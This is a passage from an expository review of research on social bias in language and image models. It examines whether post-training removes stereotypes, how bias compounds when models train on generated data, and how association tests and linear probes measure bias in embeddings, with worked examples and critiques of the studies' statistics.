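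The stereotype scores then stayed fairly stable through post-training. The average preference for stereotypes about professions, measured in log-probability, rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Yahia's team also disrupted a model's internal representation of the group in a sentence, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored the preference by copying in the original internal values. Values from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own values did, and the reverse was also true, so post-training seems to have left this part of the mechanism intact.

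These results can be consistent with a large rise in the number of women, because the two kinds of test measure different quantities. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a woman, given the job = overall odds of a woman × P(job | woman) / P(job | man)

If post-training triples the overall odds and leaves the last ratio unchanged, women's odds triple in every job, but men and women are still linked to the same jobs as before. A sentence pair that keeps the group fixed and changes the trait tests the link from group to trait, so it doesn't detect the overall shift. A uniform shift can't fully explain the older OLMo's results, because women's odds rose about tenfold in architecture and engineering but only twofold in construction from the corpus to Instruct's output.

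Some evidence also suggests that tuning weakens the link from group to job. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared the occupations that models recommend for people of different genders and countries. Llama 3 often matched pronouns with stereotypical jobs, while its instruction-tuned version gave much more balanced recommendations. The study measured distance from an even distribution, so it doesn't show whether either version was closer to its training data.

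Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Biderman and colleagues argue something similar, citing DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts and left the image model's bias in place. But the models in Yahia's study had gone through ordinary post-training, which mostly aims at helpfulness and accuracy. That their stereotypes survived it is weak evidence about post-training designed to remove stereotypes.

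### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A single share per occupation can't show why two groups differ. Plečko's causal method divides the gap between them into three parts and compares each with its real-world counterpart.

One of Plečko's examples is monthly marijuana use among white and minority (African-American or Hispanic) adults in the United States. Race might be linked to use directly, or indirectly through education and income. It might also be linked through age and sex, which differ between the groups but aren't effects of race. Plečko calls this last kind of link "spurious". "Direct" here means only that the link doesn't run through any of the listed variables.

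To separate the parts, let 0 stand for the white group and 1 for the minority group, and define

M(a, b, c) = Σ P(use | a, age, sex, education, income) × P(education, income | b, age, sex) × P(age, sex | c)

where the sum runs over all combinations of age, sex, education and income. M is the rate of marijuana use in a mixed population that takes its pattern of use from group a, its education and income from group b, and its ages and sexes from group c. Changing one group at a time splits the overall gap:

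M(1,1,1) − M(0,0,0) = [M(1,0,0) − M(0,0,0)] + [M(1,1,0) − M(1,0,0)] + [M(1,1,1) − M(1,1,0)]

The bracketed terms are the direct, indirect and spurious parts, in that order. In a 2023 national survey, they were −3.8, +0.2 and +1.8 percentage points. Minority adults were less likely to use marijuana than white adults of the same age, sex, education and income, but they were younger on average, which partly offset the difference.

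Plečko then replaced the survey data with language model output in stages. First, the model received a real respondent's details and wrote a short story that added only whether the person used marijuana. Next, it received only age, sex and race, and also generated the education and income. Finally, it generated all of the person's details. A second model extracted the answers from the stories, and its answers matched a human reader's in 96.4% of the cases that the reader could judge.

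For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the direct part changed as follows.

| What Gemma supplied | Direct part (points) | Compared with the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | – |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | Dampened |
| Marijuana use, education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 | Reversed |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | Dampened |

In the third row, Gemma's stories showed minority adults as more likely to use marijuana than otherwise similar white adults, the opposite of the survey. The direct part of the gap holds education and income constant, but it still changes when Gemma generates them. This is because the direct part is an average over people with different levels of education and income, and the population in Gemma's stories has a different mix of levels from the real one. The prompt also changed between the stages, so Gemma may have applied a different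 pattern of marijuana use when it had to generate several facts at once.

The reversal is statistically significant only in the third row. When Gemma generated everything, the uncertainty was so large that the direct part could have been strongly negative or strongly positive. The stereotype therefore appears when a user supplies a person's race, age and sex, but we can't tell whether it appears in a population that Gemma generates entirely.

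Plečko tested ten open models on this survey and two others, which covered diabetes by race and low income by sex. Three parts at three stages in three datasets give 27 effects per model. He classified an effect as reversed if its sign differed from the survey's, and otherwise as amplified if it was larger than in the survey or dampened if it was smaller. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of effects were amplified and 7% to 44% reversed. Dampening was the most common result for six of the ten models.

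The paper describes these percentages as shares of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage, but there are only 21 of those per model, and the published figures fit fractions of 27. The percentages therefore seem to include advantages, so "amplified" doesn't always mean worse for the group. Three of the nine real-world effects are also too small to distinguish from zero. If a real-world indirect effect is 0.2 ± 0.7 points, almost any effect in the model will count as amplified or reversed. This problem affects a third of the classifications, so the case studies with confidence intervals are more convincing than the totals.

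### What each design can establish

Thaler's team compared OLMo with its training text, while Plečko compared models with surveys. A gap that he counts as amplified may therefore already have been exaggerated in the training text. But his method works on any model that accepts prompts, including those with secret training data.

In principle, someone could apply the causal method to a corpus and combine the two, but this would be difficult because few passages mention a person's race, age, education, income and marijuana use together. The method also depends on assumptions about which variables affect which. If race and marijuana use share a cause that the survey doesn't record, such as neighbourhood, the direct part will include its influence.

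Neither study changed the training data, so neither can prove that a pattern in the corpus caused a pattern in the output. Yahia and colleagues came closer by comparing 25 models whose training differed only in the pretraining data. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores on both of their benchmarks closer to 50%, but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. In blends of two corpora, the stereotype score didn't change steadily with the proportions. It was 61.0% for pure Dolma, 61.9% for the other corpus alone, and 63.5% for a blend that was one-quarter Dolma.

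Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate set of smaller models that differed only in their random seed, overall scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. On the other benchmark, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. A convincing experiment would have to train several models on each version of the data, which takes a lot of compute. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) offers a way to reduce pretraining from over 500 GPU-hours to under 30 by using very small language models, whose bias develops much as it does in BERT, an older and larger model. The researchers have used these small models to test how gender imbalance and toxic text in the training data affect bias.

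## What happens when models train on generated data

People post generated images and text on the websites where developers collect training data, so a model's output can end up in its successor's training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, already contains generated ones. Imperfect training or sampling settings can make the proportions in a model's output differ slightly from those in its training data, and the next model then starts from the shifted proportions. Over successive models, the shift can compound, settle at a new level or fade.

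### Three rounds of compounding

Suppose men are 60% of the surgeons in a human-made dataset, a skew of 10 points from an even split, and every model multiplies the skew in its training data by 1.2. The first model, trained on the human data, has a skew of 12 points, so 62% of the surgeons it generates are men. If each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the skew grows to 14.4 points in the second model and 17.3 in the third, where men's share reaches 67.3%. With a multiplier of 0.8, the skew would instead shrink to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points across the three models.

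Now suppose that developers mix fresh human data into every training set. Let h be the fraction of human data, d its skew and a the multiplier. If one model's skew is s, the next model's is

s′ = a(hd + (1 − h)s)

| Human data in each later round | Men, model 1 | Men, model 2 | Men, model 3 | Men, long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 100% |
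| 50% | 62% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65% |

The loop levels off below 100% only if a(1 − h) is less than 1 and the resulting level is below 100%. With a multiplier of 1.2, the first condition requires more than one-sixth human data. Even if the loop levels off, men's share doesn't return to 60%, because every model still amplifies what it learns.

### When feedback is stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved an early result of this kind for models that label data. In their example, some people tag their photos by hand, others accept a model's tags, and the next model trains on both. If each model adds at most δ to the skew in its training data, the total amplification never exceeds δ/h, where h is the human share of the new data. If every model adds the full δ, the loop settles where s = hd + (1 − h)s + δ, with s the skew of the model's labels and d the skew of the human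 ones. Rearranging gives s − d = δ/h. The limit is 2δ when half of the new labels are human, and 5δ when a fifth are.

Random draws keep δ small, while always picking the likeliest answer can make it large. Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks.

The first experiment used small pictures, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Although the classifier picked the most likely label, it was accurate, and a classifier can't distort proportions by more than its error rate.

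The second experiment used imSitu, the set of activity photographs from the 2017 work on amplification. In activities where women were 60% to 80% of the people, their average share was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds of feedback, it reached 97% when models made 80% of the labels and 95% when they made half. Men's share also grew in male-dominated activities. Most of the increase in women's share, 20 of the 25 to 27 percentage points, was already present in the first model's predictions, before any feedback.

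In the third, GPT-2 trained partly on its own sentence completions for 13 rounds. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nearly random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. But under beam search the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the human-written completions were toxic.

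*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) later proved that a model converges to the distribution of the human data, losing any skew relative to those data, if developers keep all earlier data and the learning method, given enough data, reproduces the distribution it trains on. The second assumption rules out a permanent multiplier like the 1.2 above. Convergence may be very slow. With 10% human data, the upper bound on the error after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^−0.1, so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If the fresh human data are biased, the model converges to that bias.

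Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small GPT model for 50 rounds. Without real text, its output became extremely repetitive, but 10% real text was enough to preserve variety. They didn't measure social bias in that experiment.

### Fairness collapse in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies from Bias in Bios, which labels each biography by gender and profession. Their training set had 27,752 biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They did not balance the genders within each profession, and about 91% of the nurses in the test data are women.

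After a first round on the human-written biographies, the team compared three regimes:

- **Human-only training:** the model kept training on the same biographies.
- **Iterative regeneration:** each model wrote a new set of biographies, and the team trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on them.
- **Recursive contamination:** the model continued training on its own biographies, so changes to its weights also accumulated.

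The team generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest. The real opening stayed in the training text, so on average the model wrote only about half of each biography. In few-shot generation, the model received a profession and three real biographies as examples, then wrote a new biography.

A seed that begins with "She received her degree" already settles the person's gender, so seeded generation could hardly change the number of women. The main measure instead compares how accurately the model identifies men's and women's professions. The model is given a real biography and chooses between the correct profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. The team subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men in each of the 28 professions, squared the differences, averaged them and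 took the square root. The table gives the resulting gap in percentage points.

| Further rounds | Human-only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
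| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap didn't grow with repeated training on only human data, so repeated training alone can't explain the increase. In all four synthetic settings, the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round, but it didn't change at a steady rate after that. In the seeded recursive setting, the changes over five rounds were +2.7, −0.5, +0.5, +4.5 and −1.0, averaging about 1.2 points per round. For comparison, the initial training on human biographies had raised the gap by 2.9 points, from 10.3 to 13.2.

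Some of the changes clearly followed stereotypes. In the seeded recursive setting, the model's advantage in recognising male attorneys over female ones grew from 20.5 points to 49, with "paralegal" as the only other option. Its advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 points to 43. Results for some professions were erratic. The advantage for male physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then down to 12 in successive rounds. Attorneys, nurses and pastors account for more than half of the final sum of squares, so the overall gap depends heavily on a few professions.

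Proskurina and colleagues use "fairness collapse" to mean a rise in bias that comes before a clear loss of general ability. The first round of seeded recursive training fits this pattern. The gap grew by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely moved from 42.1% to 42.0%. After four more rounds, the MMLU score had fallen to 33.8%, but it fell almost as far, to 34.6%, when the model trained only on human text. The later decline is therefore weak evidence about the effect of generated text.

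The few-shot recursive gap returned almost to its starting level, but this probably wasn't a recovery. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A gap can shrink because a model gets worse, since a model that ignores the biography and gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero.

Two other bias tests also disagreed. In the seeded recursive setting, the score on SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gender mentioned, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The preference for stereotypical sentences on CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%. The paper doesn't give human-only results for either test. It concludes that starting each round from a fresh copy partly limits the damage, but in the few-shot setting the fresh copies ended with the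 larger gap.

### Feeding outputs back as prompts

Researchers can also feed a model its own output as prompts, without retraining it. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues gave 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", to Google's Gemma 2 2B and had it write five new ones from each. They fed the new instructions back in the same way, and the third round produced 6,250. They repeated the experiment with three sets of starting instructions, which had low, medium and high bias.

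They scored the instructions in two main ways. The keyword score is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotypical job. The embedding score is the share of all instructions whose embeddings are much closer to typical male instructions than to typical female ones, or the reverse.

| Starting bias | Embedding score, start → round 3 | Keyword score, start → round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
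| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues infer that Gemma drifts toward its own equilibrium, at an embedding score of about 0.11 to 0.13. This is plausible because the model's weights never change, so its tendencies can shift the text in the same direction every round, much as fresh human data did in the surgeon example. The three embedding scores moved closer together, but the highest was still well above the proposed equilibrium after three rounds. The lowest rose by an amount equivalent to only one or two of the 50 starting instructions. For the medium set, bias fell by one measure and rose by the other.

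The team also trained a classifier to predict gender associations from the embeddings, and used the difference between its probabilities for "male" and "female" as a third score. The order was reversed on this score, with 0.424 for the set that started with the least bias and 0.057 for the set that started with the most. Adding gender-swapped copies of instructions cut the average from 0.207 to 0.018, although the embedding score was higher with the copies than without. The swaps balance the male and female examples, so they should lower the third score almost automatically.

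These results show that repeated use of generated text needn't increase every kind of bias. They don't contradict the biography experiments, which changed the model's weights and measured accuracy on human-written text.

### Generated images in the training set

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues tested a single round of training on generated images. They replaced 20% to 100% of the pictures in two captioned datasets with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions, then trained an image-search model and two captioning models.

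As the share of generated images grew, the gap in search accuracy between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed on one dataset, and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. Half of the results for the search model showed no clear trend. For captions, the team measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones. As the share of generated images went from lowest to highest, this score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one captioning model, while the other model scored 2.2 at both the lowest and highest shares.

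Chen's team suggest that the original datasets may already have been about as skewed as the generated images, and that Stable Diffusion's blurry faces may have hidden signs of gender and age. Seshadri and colleagues found that amplification nearly vanished when they used original captions as prompts, so Chen's method may have added little gender skew to pass on. Images that people make from short prompts could have a larger effect.

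In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer loop with a chest X-ray generator. After four generations of training only on generated images, the male share had risen from 53.2% to 69.5%, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.6 per round in the surgeon example. When half of each training set was real, the fourth generation was 52.6% male. A constant multiplier of 1.6 would have given about 58%, so the simple formula doesn't describe this loop well.

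Smaller amounts of real data didn't always help. The average distance between the generated and real age distributions was 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. Generating more images didn't help either. With up to five times as many, the male share reached 74.2%, the same as in a comparison run with a constant number of images. The comparison run seems to have used the same setup that had earlier given 69.5%, so differences of about five points may be due to chance. If a classifier supplied the sex labels, it may also have made more mistakes as the images deteriorated.

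Fresh real data most clearly separates training loops in which bias stays stable from those in which it grows, but no single percentage is enough in every case. In the X-ray experiment, using half real images kept the sexes in proportion. In imSitu, using half human labels barely slowed the growth in bias, because the classifier added so much skew in one step. The seeded biographies were also about half human text, but the accuracy gap still widened.

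### When people choose what to keep

Generated images that reach a training set are often ones that people liked. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only those that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each new model trains only on samples chosen this way, the output concentrates on what the choosers like most and other kinds of image disappear.

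Selection can create a skew even if the model is perfect and the data are balanced. Suppose users always see two images of surgeons, and when one shows a man and the other a woman, they keep the man 60% of the time. If men's share is p, their share of the kept images is

p² + 2 × 0.6 × p(1 − p)

Suppose each model generates a group five percentage points more often than the group appears in its training data, and the next model trains only on that output. The group's share of the training data then rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% in three rounds, and eventually reaches 100%. If half of every training set is balanced human data, the share settles at about 55%.

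People's tastes may also change in response to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the theory. If training uses no real data, an item that starts with a large enough lead in both the output and users' preferences eventually takes over completely. Adding enough real data in every round makes the loop reach the same final state wherever it starts, and developers can influence that state by choosing which real data to add.

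Automatic filters also select samples, and their effect on bias depends on what they remove. He and colleagues kept the generated samples that were closest to real ones. With 25% real data, this improved image quality by 40%, nearly to the level of unfiltered training with 50% real data, but they didn't report its effect on the male share. Kattamuri and colleagues removed strongly stereotyped instructions. Their classifier-based bias score fell from 0.424 to 0.241 for the low-bias set, but nearly doubled from 0.140 to 0.278 for the medium one.

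## How bias is measured inside a model's representations

Researchers can examine a model's embeddings for bias instead of counting the people in its output. This avoids the need for many samples, and the result does not change with the prompt or the sampling settings. Association tests measure whether a word such as "nurse" lies closer to female words than to male ones. Probes are simple classifiers that predict an attribute, such as gender, from an embedding alone.

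### Association tests

Most association tests use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the embeddings. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

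*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. One version compares eight male and eight female names with eight words about careers and eight about family. For each name, the test subtracts its mean similarity to the family words from its mean similarity to the career words. The effect size, d, is the average result for the male names minus the average for the female names, divided by the standard deviation across all 16 names. To check whether chance could explain the difference between the averages, the test regroups the names at random and counts how often the difference is larger.

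The effect size was 1.81 in GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. An earlier study of people found 0.72 for the same association, but Caliskan's team warn that the two numbers can't be interpreted the same way, because the "subjects" in their test are words rather than people.

They also scored single words. If A is a set of female words and B a set of male ones, the score for a word w is

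(mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B) / (standard deviation of w's similarities to all the words in A and B)

The table applies this formula to invented similarities for "nurse" in three models.

| | "woman" | "she" | "man" | "he" | Difference in means | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Model 2 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.345 | 0.335 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
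| Model 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.01 |

In Model 1, the means are 0.45 and 0.25, and the standard deviation of the four similarities is 0.112, so the score is 0.20/0.112 = 1.79. The highest possible score is 2. In Model 2, the standard deviation and the difference between the means are both a tenth as large, so the score is the same. Model 3 has the largest difference between the means but the lowest score, because its similarities vary so much within each pair.

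### Why a score of 1 is not a percentage

A score of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. It doesn't measure how many generated nurses will be women, which depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and what the rest of the model does with the embedding. Of two models with the same score, one could generate women in 60% of its images of nurses and the other in 99%.

Caliskan and colleagues found that, across 50 occupations, their score for an occupation's name correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women. This is strong evidence that the embeddings contain information about who does which job. But a correlation doesn't show how many percentage points a given change in score represents, so converting scores to percentages would require fitting a line for each set of embeddings. That line would predict shares of the workforce, and predicting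 shares in a model's output would require another.

It is hard to tell whether embeddings amplify bias, because skew in the training data is measured as a percentage share and bias in the embeddings is measured in standard deviations, so the two can't be compared directly. Caliskan's team remark that methods like GloVe "substantially amplify the signal" in counts of which words occur together, because earlier pilot experiments with raw counts had given much weaker results. However, the embeddings might have removed noise from the counts without exaggerating the skew.

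Effect sizes are also relative. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used the WEAT to compare 20 "agentic" job postings with 20 "communal" ones in two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, and found effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper infers that the communal postings must be closer to female words than to male ones, but this doesn't follow. If the agentic postings were closer to male words by 0.10 on average and the communal ones by 0.04, the effect size would still be positive, although both groups leaned male. The paper also plots each posting's own association, which is the right way to check. It calls the results indirect evidence about the chat models in its main experiments, because those are different models.

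A low score is even harder to interpret. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the WEAT can confirm a particular stereotype but can't prove that none exists. The test covers only the words that someone chose. The WEAT may also err in the other direction, since *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

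### When all the embeddings look alike

Cosine similarity also depends on how a model spreads out its embeddings. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) sampled 2,000 embeddings from each of several models and compared them in pairs. The average similarity was 0.192 in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, so even unrelated words in GPT-2 look almost identical by this measure.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out this crowding when it shrinks every difference equally, as in Model 2 above. But in real models, a few directions with very large variation dominate the similarities and can hide differences along the others. Ono's team corrected for this by subtracting the average embedding and rescaling the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. They ran ten standard association tests on seven models before and after the correction. More than 30%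 of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes increased while others decreased.

In the most crowded models, the correction also improved performance on semantic similarity benchmarks. That is a good reason to prefer the corrected scores as measures of association, but it doesn't show that they predict biased output better.

Outsiders can't calculate either version for many commercial models because the developers don't release the embeddings. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, describe tests that use prompts instead. One test has a model match each word in a list, such as "home" and "career", to "Julia" or "Ben". Abramski and colleagues call these tests intrinsic, though the tests measure only the model's output, as a proxy for its representations.

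### What a probe measures

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the first group if the total is above a cut-off and the second group otherwise. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. They often report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher total to a random example from the first group than to one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the totals separate the groups perfectly.

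A high AUC shows that a probe can read an attribute from a model's representations, but not that the model associates the attribute with something else, such as an occupation. A probe may perfectly separate "She is a doctor" from "He is a doctor" even if the model has no stereotypes about doctors, because any model that handles English pronouns has to represent that difference. A stereotype would appear if the embedding of "doctor", without any pronoun, resembled the embeddings of sentences about men.

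Information that can be read from a model's representations may also have no effect on its output. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 real requests for workplace documents in two styles. The style with more features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", led to simpler and less formal responses. Signing the request with a man's or woman's name had no consistent effect, yet they found that Llama 3.2 3B encodes the gender of names in much the same place as writing style. These two findings about names may not be directly comparable, because the paper's results come from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise, so the researchers may have tested the effect of names on GPT-4 and looked for the encoding in Llama.

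### When probes fail

The AUC depends heavily on how many of the test sentences mention the group at all. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, call this proportion α. They give the other sentences, such as one about "a person", random labels, so no probe can do better than guess on them. Suppose that a probe separates the sentences that mention men from those that mention women, and places the neutral ones in between. It then has to guess only when neither sentence in a pair mentions a group. Such pairs are (1 − α)² of the total, and the probe gets half of them right, so

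AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

If every sentence mentions a group, the AUC is 1. If only 30% do, the AUC is 0.755, even though the model is the same. The full formula also accounts for overlap between groups, which lowers the AUC further.

Hai and Li tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for gender, race, religion and age. They inserted pairs of terms such as "man" and "woman" into 340 sentence contexts and wrote neutral versions of the same sentences. When every sentence mentioned a group, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences mentioned a group, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula predicts 0.755, and the results were probably lower because the probes had few examples to learn from.

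The models differed widely despite their perfect scores. Hai and Li also measured the distance between two groups in units of the spread within each group, and it ranged from about 8 to 40 across models. Any distance above 4 gives an AUC of nearly 1, so the AUC can't be used to rank these models. The distances also depend on wording, and fell by about half when a language model paraphrased the sentences into more natural English.

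A score near 0.5 is just as ambiguous, because the model could be unbiased or the test could be too small. With 300 test sentences, even the best possible probe has only about a 50% chance of detecting a group mentioned in 5.5% of the sentences. If the group appears in half that share, the test needs four times as many sentences for the same chance of detection. Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below this limit as "underpowered", not as evidence of an unbiased model.

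A linear probe may also separate groups poorly if their representations lie on a curved surface, because the probe's boundary is flat. A probe can also rely on a feature that is only correlated with the attribute. When Hai and Li made gender correlate strongly with sentence type in the training set, the AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. More flexible classifiers didn't solve these problems and usually did worse than linear ones. In the mixed data, the last layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT was never the best one to probe, although many association tests, including those by Ono and colleagues, use the last layer.

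Another experiment comes closer to measuring a stereotype. Hai and Li took a probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender terms and applied it to neutral sentences about 16 occupations. It distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The direction that separates "man" from "woman" therefore also partly separates jobs by whether men or women usually do them.

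A new probe trained directly on the neutral sentences scored 1.000, but it may only have recognised the 16 occupations, because the study's usual data split meant the same occupation could appear in both the training and test sentences. Sixteen occupations is also a small number to generalise from.

### What debiasing left behind

If gender information can lie in many directions, removing one of them may lower a bias score without removing much of the bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this for two methods of debiasing word embeddings. Both methods defined a word's bias as its embedding's component along the direction from "she" to "he". One set this component to zero for words that aren't gendered by definition. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single coordinate, which users could drop.

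Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for gender and one for the kind of work. "Nurse" is at (−2, 3), "receptionist" at (−2, 2) and "engineer" at (2, −3). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 3), (0, 2) and (0, −3). This removes the bias by the original definition, but "nurse" is still near "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so a classifier could still treat "nurse" and "receptionist" alike.

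Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings and grouped their debiased versions into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words with the first debiasing method and 85.6% with the second, compared with about 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender for 88.9% of them with the first method and 96.5% with the second.

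These were extreme words, with "rookie" and "training_camp" among the most male and "petite" and "breastfeeding" among the most female. Some of the clustering may reflect ordinary topics, and an embedding that no longer grouped words about sport would lose useful information. Still, Gonen and Goldberg give a realistic example of the danger, a CV-screening program that learns to favour words associated with men without being given the applicant's gender.

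Later work found that gender information is similarly spread across the coordinates of BERT's embeddings, which depend on the surrounding sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a classifier using only the most informative coordinate predicted gender with over 77% accuracy, and one using all the others was over 92% accurate.

### Training data and bias in 131 CLIP models

Association tests take little compute, so researchers can run them on many models and look for the causes of high scores. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 versions of CLIP, covering 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. CLIP, the source of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, learns to place an image close to its caption in a shared space, so researchers can compare pictures with words as well as words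 with words.

Each of the 26 tests measured whether a model associated pleasant words or images more with one category than with another. The categories included racial groups, men and women, and young and old people. For comparison, the team also tested flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. None of the tests concerned occupations.

The training data predicted the scores better than anything else. The team compared other families of datasets with CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with a generic marker. For most of these families, effect sizes were on average 0.31 to 0.61 higher than for models trained on CC12M. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

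The largest increase, 0.61, was for models trained on DFN, a family of datasets that developers made by using a neural network to select image–caption pairs from a larger collection called CommonPool. Models trained on versions of CommonPool averaged 0.40 above the reference. Filtering could plausibly amplify a skew. For example, if the filter scores captions about nurses as matching pictures of women better than pictures of men, it will keep more pictures of women. But Ghate's team did not test this mechanism, and they compared existing models instead of training new ones that differed only in the filter.

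Their regression also pooled all 26 tests, eight of which compared flowers with insects or instruments with weapons. A model that associates flowers with pleasant things therefore counts as more biased. The coefficients are good evidence that the choice of data affects associations in general, but they don't show how much of the increase involved associations with people.

Ghate and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. They report that intrinsic bias often correlates with performance (r between 0.3 and 0.8). The table shows which tests produced these correlations.

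| Test | Average effect size | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.49 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Race | 0.25 | 0.35 when both groups and attributes were images |
| Gender | 0.36 | −0.51 for images of people with words, −0.27 for text only |
| Age | 0.01 | None reported as significant |

All the correlations above 0.35 came from tests that did not involve people. A simple explanation is that a better model distinguishes flowers from insects more clearly, which increases the effect size. For race, only one combination of images and text gave a significant positive correlation.

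Better-performing models tended to have lower gender scores, where a positive score means that a model associates women with pleasant things more than it does men. Ghate's team suggest that optimising for performance may reinforce gender stereotypes. However, the average score was positive, so a decrease brings a typical model closer to treating the groups equally, unless the score falls so far that the model favours men.

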